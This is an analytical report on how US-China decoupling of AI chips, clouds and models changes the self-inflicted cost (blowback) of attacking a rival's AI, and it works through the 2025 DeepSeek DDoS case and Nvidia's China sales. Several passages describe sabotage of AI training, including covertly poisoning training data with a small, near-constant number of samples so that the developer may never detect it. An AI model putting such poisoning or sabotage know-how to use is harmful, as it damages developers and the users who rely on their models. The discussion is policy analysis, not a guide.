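# Separate national AI chip, cloud and model stacks, and whether attacking a rival's still hurts the attacker

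## Background: why an attack can hurt the attacker, and what an AI stack is

The United States and China both have large AI industries, and each government wants its own industry to depend less on the other country's. This separation matters because of an old idea about conflict between states, that a country may leave a rival alone because its own firms would share the damage. If one government stopped a rival's AI training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a model), which of its own companies would lose money?

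Whether an attack on an AI training run also hurts the attacker depends largely on where the run takes place and who owns the equipment. Suppose a Chinese developer trains its model on Nvidia chips in a rented data center in Southeast Asia. An American attack on that run would hurt the developer, but it might also cost the data center's owner its rent, and the owner could be an American company. If the run were in a data center inside China, full of Huawei chips, it would be hard to name an American firm that would lose anything. Harm that the attack itself does to the attacker's own economy, apart from any retaliation, is usually called blowback. Decoupling, the separation of two countries' suppliers, customers and technology by law or by choice, should make cases like the second more common.

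### Four ways to prevent a cyberattack

The American political scientist Joseph Nye gave the best-known version of this idea for cyberspace, listing it as one of four ways to prevent attacks. The other three are punishment, denial and norms. Punishment means threatening to hit back, whether with a cyberattack, sanctions or military force. Denial means defending a network so well, or restoring it so fast, that an attacker gains too little to justify the effort. Norms work through reputation, because a state that breaks a widely shared rule, such as one against hitting civilian power supplies in peacetime, loses standing with countries it wants on its side.

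Entanglement, the remaining one, works without anyone acting against the attacker. Nye uses the term for an interdependence that makes a successful attack hurt the attacker as well as the victim. Unlike punishment, it works even when nobody can identify the attacker. His example is a Chinese cyberattack on the American power grid. A long blackout would do great damage to the American economy, and because the two economies depend on each other, it would hurt China too. American shops and factories would stop ordering, and Chinese exporters would lose sales whether or not anyone ever proved who caused the blackout.

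Nye also gives an example from outside cyberspace in which this reasoning seems to have worked. In 2009 China's army wanted Beijing to sell some of its dollar holdings in retaliation for American arms sales to Taiwan. Officials at the central bank warned that this would be expensive for China itself, and the government decided against it. Blowback restrained China in this case because officials responsible for assessing the cost took part in the decision and won the argument.

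He puts two limits on the idea. Precise attacks on minor economic targets may cause little blowback, and a state with few links to the world economy, such as North Korea, has little to lose by damaging it. Both limits matter for AI. One training run is a far narrower target than a power grid, and stopping it might set a developer back by months while leaving almost every other firm in both countries untouched. Decoupling would remove little restraint on such an attack, because there was hardly any before. A country that cuts its ties to a rival's suppliers also moves roughly toward North Korea's position, at least in that industry.

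Strong economic ties can also fail to prevent war. European states traded heavily with one another in 1914 and went to war anyway, most of them expecting a short war with limited losses. Trade with the United States did not stop Japan from attacking Pearl Harbor, and Nye thinks the American embargo was part of the cause, because it made Japanese leaders fear strangulation if they waited. The Japanese case raises a problem for today's export controls (rules that require a government license before certain goods or technology go to foreign users), because it suggests that cutting a tie can give a country a motive to attack while reducing the harm it would suffer from attacking.

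Scholars disagree about whether entanglement has ever stopped a cyberattack. Stefan Soesanto (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, finds no example that supports it and gives four that point the other way:

- Allies spy on one another, as the Snowden leaks showed.
- According to an American indictment, Chinese hackers installed malware at a New Jersey aircraft-servicing company about a month after President Xi had promised President Obama an end to commercial cybertheft.
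- Hackers with suspected links to North Korea went after Chinese security researchers, although the North Korean economy depends on Beijing.
- In 2017 attackers whom a security firm tied to a Russian state institute planted the Triton malware in a Saudi refinery, at a time when Moscow wanted good relations with the kingdom.

All the cases except Triton are espionage, which weakens the argument considerably. A spy copies data and leaves the victim's business running, so the theft doesn't disrupt anything the spy's own country relies on. Nye says that China has proved harder to deter from stealing trade secrets than from attacking the grid. Triton is the better counterexample because its makers built it to disable safety systems and cause physical harm. But losing one Saudi refinery would not obviously have cost Russian firms anything, so the case is close to Nye's exception for narrow targets.

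The evidence for Nye's argument is also incomplete. Outsiders rarely see a decision not to attack, and if the American grid has stayed up, fear of retaliation may explain that just as well as trade does. It remains plausible that entanglement deters very large attacks, but nobody has demonstrated it.

In *Conceptualizing Cyber Deterrence by Entanglement* (2018), Aaron Brantly treats entanglement as something states could build. He argues that threats and defenses have had limited success in cyberspace because the parties have unequal resources, victims struggle to identify attackers, and attackers vary widely. He proposes mutual technical dependence, so that disrupting a rival's networks would be against a state's own interest. Decoupling is close to the opposite of that proposal.

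### The layers of an AI stack

An AI stack is the set of layers that an AI service depends on. The bottom layer is the chip factories, including foundries, which make chips that other companies design. The factories produce accelerators, the chips built for AI arithmetic. Operators install thousands of them in data centers, to use themselves or rent out. A software layer lets programmers run their code on a particular make of accelerator. The top layer is the model, which its developer trains once and then runs repeatedly to answer users. Running the model this way is called inference.

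| Layer | American example | Chinese example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Intel | SMIC |
| Accelerators | Nvidia's H200 | Huawei's Ascend series |
| Data centers | Amazon Web Services | Alibaba Cloud |
| Software | Nvidia's CUDA | Huawei's CANN |
| Models | OpenAI's GPT series | DeepSeek's V4 series |

The two stacks in the table are less self-contained than they look. Nvidia designs its accelerators in the United States, but TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* uses a wider definition of the stack, with eight layers from raw materials to applications. By its account, American dominance in advanced AI chips depends on a range of foreign manufacturers, and on equipment and materials that sometimes come from a single supplier in Asia or Europe. On the same analysis, China is the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency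 across the whole stack, but it isn't there yet, and its developers still complain that they lack computing power.

The consulting firm BCG (2026) found that the United States and China are each developing a stack to reduce their dependence on the other, which is making the stacks increasingly incompatible. The divergence is clearest in software. According to a summary of the study, ENTER.CO's *EE. UU. y China dividen la inteligencia artificial*, code written for CUDA will not run directly on Huawei's Ascend chips and needs changes to work with CANN. A multinational may therefore have to keep two systems. Apple already works with Alibaba on AI in China and with OpenAI elsewhere.

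A stack can still combine layers from different countries. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) describes American-owned data centers that rent capacity to firms serving Chinese models to users around the world. The firms can do this because many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. A user in Brazil might query a Chinese model running on an American chip in an American-owned data center, and an attack on that data center would hurt both American and Chinese companies.

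### Why a state might attack, and the claim under test

One motive for an attack is fear of falling behind for good. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects that if a state's AI project might give it a strategic monopoly, rivals would disable the project first, a standoff known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A more ordinary motive is military. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that as armed forces come to rely on AI, the data centers that train and run it could become targets, as airfields and missile silos were in the Cold War. The same paper expects some operations to target the economy instead, for example research in materials or quantum technology that AI is speeding up.

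The United States has said that it may answer a cyberattack by whatever means it chooses, but it has no strategy specific to AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls this a significant gap and asks for credible commitments to respond to attacks on AI infrastructure with measures such as economic sanctions. As long as the threat of punishment stays vague, deterrence depends more on defenses, norms and blowback.

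The worry about decoupling is that it takes the blowback away. As an argument it has four links:

1. The American and Chinese stacks have separated.
2. So an attack on the rival's stack no longer reaches the attacker's own firms.
3. So the cost of attacking falls.
4. So attacks become more likely.

Each link can fail separately, even if the one before it holds.

Governments are pushing for separate AI stacks. Alicia García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, points to Pax Silica, a coalition the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, and to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China set up with 29 countries in July 2026. Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* that, in a leaked letter, the State Department told 35 partner nations they could not belong to both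 American and Chinese initiatives.

García-Herrero nonetheless thinks a clean break is impossible, because policy can restrict hardware but software crosses any border. The hardware restrictions are also incomplete. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) lists prosecutions over smuggled Nvidia chips and complaints that Chinese firms rent computing power abroad, a practice that a US rule of November 2026 is meant to end. Separation can be hard even within one country. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, notes that Washington has ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, while Microsoft offers a DeepSeek model to its cloud customers.

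Two countries with separate chips, clouds and models may still share a supplier further down, such as a chip factory in Taiwan, and an attack on that supplier would hurt both. But sharing a supplier doesn't mean that every attack hurts both countries. If two rival developers buy chips from the same factory and someone stops one developer's training run, the factory keeps working and the other developer is unaffected. So an attack may still hurt the attacker after the stacks are separated, and some attacks would not have hurt the attacker even before the separation.

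Whether an attack hurts the attacker may also depend on who the attacker is. American companies design nearly all the AI chips now in data centers, according to Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold more than half of the cloud market. An American attack on computing outside China could easily hit systems that an American company owns. Chinese firms own much less of what American AI runs on, although China controls raw materials that the hardware needs.

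**Cost.** Blowback is only one of the costs that an attacker faces. Suppose a government attacks when

B > P + N + E,

where B is the gain it expects (already reduced for the chance that defenses hold), P is the punishment it expects, N is the loss of standing and E is the blowback. Decoupling lowers E and leaves P and N where they were. Even if E falls to zero, the decision changes only for attacks whose gain is larger than P + N but smaller than P + N + E. To take invented numbers, if punishment and lost standing come to $50 billion and blowback to $2 billion, decoupling tempts the government only toward attacks that are worth between $50 billion and $52 billion to it. If blowback was $40 billion, the range is twenty times as wide. The size of E before decoupling therefore matters as much as how far it has fallen, and E restrains a government only if its leaders care about the firms that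 bear the loss.

**Likelihood.** *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes destroying data centers as a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, and notes that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime. A government at peace may therefore hold back even if an attack would not hurt it.

Attacks could also become more likely even if they hurt the attacker as much as before. An Asia Times article attributes cyberespionage more to technological rivalry than to trade, and warns that decoupling might intensify that rivalry. It is uncertain whether sabotage follows the same pattern, because espionage is much more common and less risky. If it does, decoupling would raise B while lowering E, so a rise in attacks would be weak evidence of how much blowback had deterred them.

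## Define the attack and list the ways harm can come back

An estimate of blowback has to start by specifying which company the attacker hits, what stops working, and for how long. Taking a chatbot offline for an afternoon and wrecking a chip factory are both attacks on a rival's AI, but they would hurt different companies for very different lengths of time.

### Five kinds of attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* ranks attacks on AI projects by how far they escalate a conflict, from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. This ranking helps in guessing how the victim will respond, but it is little help in judging how much the attack will hurt the attacker. A covert operation that spoiled a chip factory's output could hurt the attacker's own firms far more than an open attack that stopped a single data center.

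Sorting attacks by their effect on the victim works better. Spying drops out, since it disrupts nothing, and five kinds remain.

| Attack | What the victim loses | How long the loss lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting a service | Sales, and some users who don't return | Hours to days |
| Halting a training run | Computing time and an earlier release date | Days to months |
| Quietly corrupting a run | The money spent on the run, and a model it could rely on | Until someone finds the fault and retrains, if anyone does |
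| Destroying hardware or its power supply | The equipment and everything that ran on it | Days for a minor power fault, possibly years for a building full of accelerators |
| Disabling a supplier | Future equipment, while existing equipment keeps working | Months to years, depending on stocks and alternatives |

Only the first row rests on measured cases. The other durations are rough guesses from how developers train models and replace equipment.

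**Interrupting a service.** Attackers usually do this with a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a server with traffic from many machines until real users can't get through. The machines often belong to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices such as home routers and cameras. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a US federal investigator who tested one large botnet estimated that thirty seconds of its traffic might cost a victim between $500 and $10,000. Services also fail without an attacker. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Outage Shakes AI Service Used by 355M Worldwide*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot went down for about seven hours in 2026, and the company didn't disclose why.

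**Halting a training run.** Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so the damage depends on whether those copies survive. Suppose an attacker cuts the cooling on day 60 of a 90-day run and repairs take two weeks. If the developer has a copy from that morning, it loses about two weeks. If the attacker also deletes every copy, the developer loses the 60 days of work as well.

**Quietly corrupting a run.** An insider or a hacker tampers with the training data or the model itself, leaving the developer with a worse model. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that training results are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, so the developer may blame its own design and never look for a saboteur. The method may also take little effort. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research in which corrupting a language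 model took a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, however large the training set was.

**Destroying hardware or power.** Frontier AI equipment is concentrated in a few places. Amazon's Indiana site for the AI developer Anthropic has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts, according to estimates given by Help Net Security. A victim that lost such a site couldn't simply move its work to an older building, even if it found replacement chips, because the densest racks need liquid cooling and older data centers would have to be rebuilt to provide it. Losing only power is less serious because the chips survive and can restart once the electricity returns.

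**Disabling a supplier.** The victim may notice nothing at first, because its existing accelerators and chatbot keep working, but its next shipment doesn't come. The supplier's other customers lose their shipments too, and some of them may be in the attacker's country, so this kind of attack seems the most likely to hurt the attacker.

One operation can have several of these effects. Cutting the power to stop a training run also interrupts any service running in the same building. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states spare data centers that just run consumer services, but this is possible only if the developer trains its models somewhere else.

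### Six routes back to the attacker

Harm can return to the attacker's economy in at least six ways:

- **Lost sales to the victim.** A firm in the attacker's country sells chips, software or computing time to the victim, and the victim stops buying. The effect can also run the other way. A developer whose accelerators burn will want new ones, and if export controls allow the sale, an American chip company might gain from the fire.
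- **Lost supply from the victim.** Firms in the attacker's country use the victim's products. A software company whose program sends its questions to a Chinese model loses that function while the model is offline.
- **Shared premises.** The victim rents space in a building where the attacker's firms also rent, or which one of them owns. When Iran targeted Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, the outages spread across the region.
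- **Malicious code that spreads.** The attacker writes a program for one network and it escapes to others, as the NotPetya malware did in 2017 and Stuxnet, built to sabotage Iran's nuclear program, did before it.
- **A corrupted product that the victim passes on.** If the victim releases a model with a hidden fault, the attacker's own firms may download it and build on it. This needs a fault that buyers can't see. A model that is obviously bad will find few users, so corruption that only makes it weaker should pass on little harm.
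- **Falls in asset prices.** Investors in the attacker's country own shares in the victim or its suppliers, or the attack frightens the whole market.

Most attacks can harm the attacker through only some of these routes. Flooding a chatbot with traffic puts no code on the victim's machines and no fault in its model, so harm can't come back through the fourth or fifth route. Halting a run that nobody outside the company depends on also rules out the second.

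### The transmission test

A dependency is shared if both rivals need it, whether it is a supplier, a component, a building or a model. A shared dependency matters only if a given attack would carry harm back through it, so the number of shared dependencies does not measure restraint. Harm can also reach the attacker without a shared dependency, so there are four possible cases.

| | Harm reaches the attacker's firms | Harm does not reach them |
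|---|---|---|
| The rivals share a dependency | American and Chinese firms rent space in the same data center in Southeast Asia. An American operation cuts its power, and both go offline. | Developers in both countries use chips from the same Taiwanese factory. An American operation halts one Chinese training run, and the factory keeps working. |
| The rivals do not share one | An American strike destroys a data center in China that uses only Chinese equipment. American funds that own shares in its operator lose money. | An American operation takes a Chinese chatbot offline for a day. It has only Chinese users and runs on Huawei chips in China. |

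The same dependency can belong in a different column when the attack changes. If someone stopped the Taiwanese factory itself, the harm would reach both countries. The harm also depends on how long a stoppage lasts. A three-day stoppage at a supplier may not harm a customer with a month of parts in its warehouse, but a three-month stoppage would leave it short.

Decoupling moves cases from the top row to the bottom row. This reduces blowback only where the harm used to travel through something the rivals shared, as in the data center in Southeast Asia. Separating the suppliers does not protect American funds that own Chinese shares, which would require separating the investments too.

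The practical test is whether anyone can name a company in the attacker's country and state what it would stop selling or receiving. If nobody can, the attack may still hurt the attacker, but the analyst has no basis for estimating how much.

### The attack DeepSeek reported in January 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and within about a week its free app had passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store. On the evening of January 27, China time, DeepSeek (2025) began reporting trouble on its status page. Shortly after midnight it blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations, but existing users could still log in. The trouble affected the web chat and also the API, which other companies' programs use to reach the model. DeepSeek announced a fix three times by February 1 and closed the incident on February 8.

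The service wasn't down for those twelve days. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek faces malicious attacks after surging in popularity* (2025) reported that the attacks never took it completely offline, and TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025) put the disruption at several days. The limit on registrations mainly affected foreigners, because DeepSeek reportedly kept its usual registration open only to people with mainland Chinese phone numbers, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025). The newspaper's reporter also found the API developer platform closed for maintenance on the morning of January 29.

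Attacks may not have caused all of this. *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), by NSFOCUS, a Chinese security firm that sells protection against DDoS attacks, describes several waves between January 20 and 28. The waves against the API before January 28 lasted 35 minutes on average, and those against the chat system over an hour. All the waves it describes total roughly five hours, far less than the several days of trouble. NSFOCUS may have missed a good deal, because XLab, another Chinese security firm, saw the attackers switch on January 27 to traffic that imitates ordinary users and is harder to filter out. DeepSeek was also gaining users very quickly. Dan Raywood's article *DeepSeek Faces Down Attack Upon Launch* quotes the security executive Ilia Kolochenko, who thought it possible that the company couldn't handle its legitimate traffic and presented the failure as an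 attack. XLab's and NSFOCUS's observations make it hard to believe that there was no attack, but overload may well have prolonged the trouble.

Nobody has publicly established who attacked DeepSeek. The company didn't identify the attackers, and it hadn't answered questions about the source when The Record published *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. NSFOCUS traced 20 percent of the attack infrastructure to the United States, 17 percent to Britain and 9 percent to Australia, and inferred a professional team from how quickly the attackers followed DeepSeek to a new network address. XLab found that all the addresses used to guess passwords were American, but half of them were exits of virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Attackers also use other people's machines, so a machine's location is weak evidence of who is behind an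 attack.

The best lead on who attacked DeepSeek is a rented botnet. XLab reported in Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025) that two botnets for hire, HailBot and RapperBot, joined the attack on January 30. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old in Oregon, with running RapperBot. Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026) reported that he signed an agreement to plead guilty a year later but had not yet entered the plea in court. Foltz rented the botnet to paying customers, so his being American doesn't make the United States the attacker. KrebsOnSecurity reports that his most frequent customers extorted online businesses, including gambling operations based in China. Prosecutors didn't mention DeepSeek when they announced the charge. The customer who ordered that attack may never be known,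 because Foltz admitted wiping the logs about once a week and the surviving attack data begins in April 2025.

**Losses outside China.** No press or security report named a firm outside China that lost money because DeepSeek was disrupted, though some probably lost a little. Foreign developers who relied on the API had to wait or use another model. The attacks peaked in the early hours of January 28 in Beijing, which was the afternoon in New York, and XLab thought the attackers might have been aiming at DeepSeek's overseas services. Newspapers would rarely cover a small software company losing a few hours of use, so the lack of reports is good evidence only against large losses. Because R1 was open-weight, developers with enough computing power could run their own copy. American competitors may have gained, since people who couldn't register with DeepSeek could use ChatGPT instead.

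Two events that look like blowback from the attack on DeepSeek almost certainly weren't. American shares fell sharply on January 27, and TechTarget's *DeepSeek claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service* reported Nvidia's shares still down roughly 16 to 17 percent soon afterwards. Investors sold because DeepSeek's models seemed good and cheap, so a failure of its service should have reassured them. In March the social network X suffered outages, which Global Times' *Musk’s X outage linked to same botnet that targeted DeepSeek* (2025) linked to the RapperBot botnet, citing XLab. Those outages came from a separate attack with the same botnet, not from DeepSeek's own outage.

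By the transmission test, the API was a dependency that DeepSeek shared with some foreign companies, and the attack transmitted a small, unmeasured harm through it. The case can't show whether blowback restrains governments, because there is no evidence that a government was involved.

### Treating "China's AI" as one target

The assessment goes wrong if the analyst asks how "an attack on China's AI" would hurt the United States without first defining the attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development by corrupting the data behind it. They don't advocate doing so. They conclude that such operations would probably not amount to a use of force, though some might be unlawful intervention, depending partly on the source of the data and the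 attacker's aim.

The source of the poisoned data matters at least as much for blowback. If the United States corrupted recordings from the Chinese army's own sensors, it is hard to see how an American company would suffer. If it planted false text on public websites that Chinese developers copy, American developers might copy the same pages. A small number of poisoned samples can be enough to damage a model, so theirs could be harmed too, even if the two countries no longer shared any chips or data centers.

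Treating the industry as one target can make the harm to the attacker look far too large. Suppose, with invented figures, that American firms sell $20 billion a year to China's AI industry and that halting one developer's run would cost them $50 million in sales. Counting the whole trade as the cost of that attack would overstate it by a factor of 400. The opposite mistake is to conclude, because the January 2025 disruption cost American firms almost nothing, that they would be just as safe if someone disabled a factory that supplies both countries.

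## Trace the accelerators: who still sells AI chips to whom

Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers came to $25 billion in the year to January 2025. An attack on Chinese AI would cost the company far less than that figure suggests, partly because its legal trade in AI chips with China has nearly stopped, and partly because most of what an attacker could destroy belongs to customers who have already paid.

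### What a chip seller can lose

A chip seller's "exposure" to a country can mean three things. Current sales are the chips it delivers and bills for there this quarter. The installed base is every chip its customers there already run. Future orders are what those customers will buy later.

Suppose, with invented prices, that a Chinese company has paid Nvidia $250 million for 10,000 H200 accelerators and plans to buy 2,000 more next year for $50 million. An American attack then destroys its data center. The company loses $250 million of equipment, but Nvidia already has the money. Nvidia's future revenue depends on what the company does next.

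| After the attack | Change in Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|
| The company gives up on AI | Loses the $50 million order |
| It rebuilds with Huawei chips | Loses the $50 million order |
| It rebuilds with Nvidia chips, and Washington allows the sale | Keeps the order and gains up to $250 million |
| The attack only stopped a training run, and the chips survive | None |

Even the $50 million overstates the harm. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75 percent for the quarter to July 2026, so losing the order before making the chips would cost it about $37.5 million in gross profit. If another customer bought the same chips, it would lose nothing. A seller loses more when it has already made goods that nobody else wants, as happened to Nvidia in 2025.

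### From the 2022 controls to the H20

The United States imposed its first sweeping limits on AI chip sales to China in October 2022. Nvidia and other designers responded with chips that fell just below the performance thresholds. According to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, Washington tightened the rules a year later to catch those chips and to cover companies operating abroad but headquartered in China. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide license requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the requirement, but it did not formally replace it until November 2026.

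Nvidia responded to the 2023 rules by designing the H20, a weaker accelerator for Chinese buyers. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for it, which stopped sales. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge because it had stock and parts on order for a chip with few buyers elsewhere. The administration reversed course that summer and granted licenses in August. Huang agreed to give the government 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under those licenses, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition for the missing orders.

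The H20 ban is the closest available measure of what Nvidia loses when Chinese demand disappears overnight. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge and also lost sales. But its *Revenue by Market Platform* puts total revenue at $44.1 billion in the quarter of the ban and $46.7 billion in the next, because demand elsewhere grew by more than Chinese demand fell. An attack on a single Chinese developer would remove much less demand than a ban covering all of them.

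### The H200 needed permission from both governments

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is two generations behind its newest chips, called Rubin, and it is much more powerful than the H20. A rule that took effect in January 2026 replaced the presumption that Washington would refuse a license with a case-by-case review, which also covered AMD's MI325X. Financial Express lists the conditions:

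- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- H200s that entered the United States on their way to China faced a 25 percent tariff.

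The trade was much smaller than the license numbers suggest. The Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to data that a House committee released and Business Standard reported. Yet AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that H200 exports so far had been "minimal". Around ten Chinese firms had clearance by May, but none had yet received a delivery. The Chinese government could still turn away chips that the United States had licensed.

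Beijing kept most of the H200s out of mainland China. Nvidia said in an August filing that the Chinese government was restricting H200 sales. That month the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licenses issued case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The US apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong can't supply enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By early November several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more waited in Hong Kong for permission to enter.

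On November 17 Kress, by then the interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to October 25. Nvidia didn't say how much of that came from H200s. Kress gave no reason for stopping, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The timing suggests political pressure. Huang had resigned the week before, after reports of a relationship with a woman whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence, and on November 16 Washington had restricted chip sales to foreign data centers that serve Chinese firms. Huang returned as chief executive on November 23, but there was no sign by early December that shipments had resumed.

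The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales of $2.4 billion, which would come to $4,000 a chip. An H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so Nvidia can't have booked all of them as sales in that quarter. By Kessler's account, it had shipped very few before mid-July. Most of the stock may still have belonged to Nvidia, or to a company between Nvidia and the buyers. The press figure of 600,000 may also be too high.

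Whoever owns those chips would bear the loss if someone destroyed them. At an assumed $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, several times what Nvidia earned from licensed sales in its best recent quarter. But chips in a warehouse aren't connected to anything, so a fire or a missile could destroy them but a cyberattack couldn't.

### What Nvidia still earned from Chinese customers

In October 2025 Huang said of Nvidia's position in China, "We went from 95% market share to 0%." CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* quotes the remark alongside his later testimony. Nvidia's own accounts give a different impression. The figures below come from *Segment Information*, part of its annual filing, and the shares are calculated from the totals there.

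| Fiscal year ending | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20 percent |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19 percent |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9 percent |

Nvidia's reported China revenue and Huang's "0%" can both be true because they measure different things. Nvidia counts revenue by where a customer has its headquarters, and it warns that the chips may go somewhere else. If a Beijing company buys accelerators for a data center in Malaysia, the sale appears under China. Huang was talking about accelerators sold into China itself, after the H20 trade had collapsed. He also gave that figure months into the fiscal year, and Nvidia had sold H20s freely until April.

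Products other than AI chips make up only part of the $19.7 billion. Nvidia sold $22.2 billion of goods outside its data-center business worldwide that year. Even if Chinese customers bought a fifth of them, that would be about $4.4 billion, leaving about $15 billion of data-center equipment. Some of this must be H20s sold before the ban, and much of the rest was probably bought for data centers abroad.

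Smuggled chips aren't counted as sales to China if the first buyer had its headquarters elsewhere. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, roughly as much as a quarter of Nvidia's licensed sales. Huang had long said there was no evidence of smuggling. On December 3, he told senators he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia is paid when it sells to the first buyer, so an attack that destroyed smuggled chips would cost it nothing and might even bring it new orders through the same middlemen.

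### Huawei and the other Chinese chipmakers

Chinese accelerators now supply much of the home market, though estimates of their share vary widely. The brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia and Huawei at about 40 percent each of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, put Nvidia's share that year at 55 percent. The two estimates may count different things, for example by including or leaving out smuggled chips or chips in foreign data centers.

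Bernstein forecast that in 2026 Nvidia's share would fall to about 8 percent and Huawei's would rise to about 50 percent, leaving 42 percent for everyone else, up from 20 percent in 2025. Much of that growth would go to other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba, although the figure also includes AMD's sales. Bernstein published before the H200 deliveries began, but those probably didn't upset the forecast, since $2.4 billion is about 5 percent of the $50 billion a year that Huang once said China's AI market was worth.

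Huawei's best commercial chips, the Ascend 950 series, are roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures, according to analysts cited by ChinaTechNews. They still lag well behind Nvidia's newest products. Huawei makes up some of the difference by wiring many chips together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system can match Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 on some measures, Wang said, but it costs $8 million, more than smaller developers can afford. Using more chips per system also makes a shortage worse.

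Chinese chipmakers are selling almost everything they can make, so output, not demand, limits their sales. SMIC, the foundry that Chinese chip designers depend on most, is running at 98 percent of capacity, according to Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank. He said buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest chips.

It is less clear which leading Chinese models have been trained on Chinese chips. DeepSeek said it had adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips, but that may mean only that the chips can handle inference. Training is harder, because thousands of accelerators have to work together for weeks and a fault in one can interrupt the rest. Analysts told the Associated Press in June that training models like DeepSeek's still relied on Nvidia, and the evidence on V4 is consistent with that.

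Because of this split, an American operation against DeepSeek's chatbot might hit Huawei hardware, while one against its next training run would more likely hit Nvidia hardware. Nvidia would lose revenue only if either attack changed what DeepSeek bought next, and DeepSeek can no longer legally buy H200s from it.

### The argument that selling chips keeps China dependent

Huang has argued for years that the United States gains by selling to China, because Chinese developers who build on Nvidia rely on American technology, while a ban would give Chinese rivals a protected market in which to improve. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that America does best when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. He also accepted that Americans should get the most advanced chips before anyone else. The Trump administration has made a similar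 case. Kessler said in January that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in this argument, but evidence supports it. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia held about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. Huawei has since grown to rival or lead Nvidia there. Software should also prolong the dependence, because each year of work on CUDA makes it harder to move to Huawei's CANN.

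Supporters of controls reply that China was always going to build its own chips. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose models compete with Chinese ones, wrote in January 2026 that "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips". In his view, Chinese chipmakers need many years to catch up, and selling to China gives it a large boost in the meantime. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren's objection that the sales could let the Chinese military use American AI technology against the United States. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted to permanently block China's access to advanced chips.

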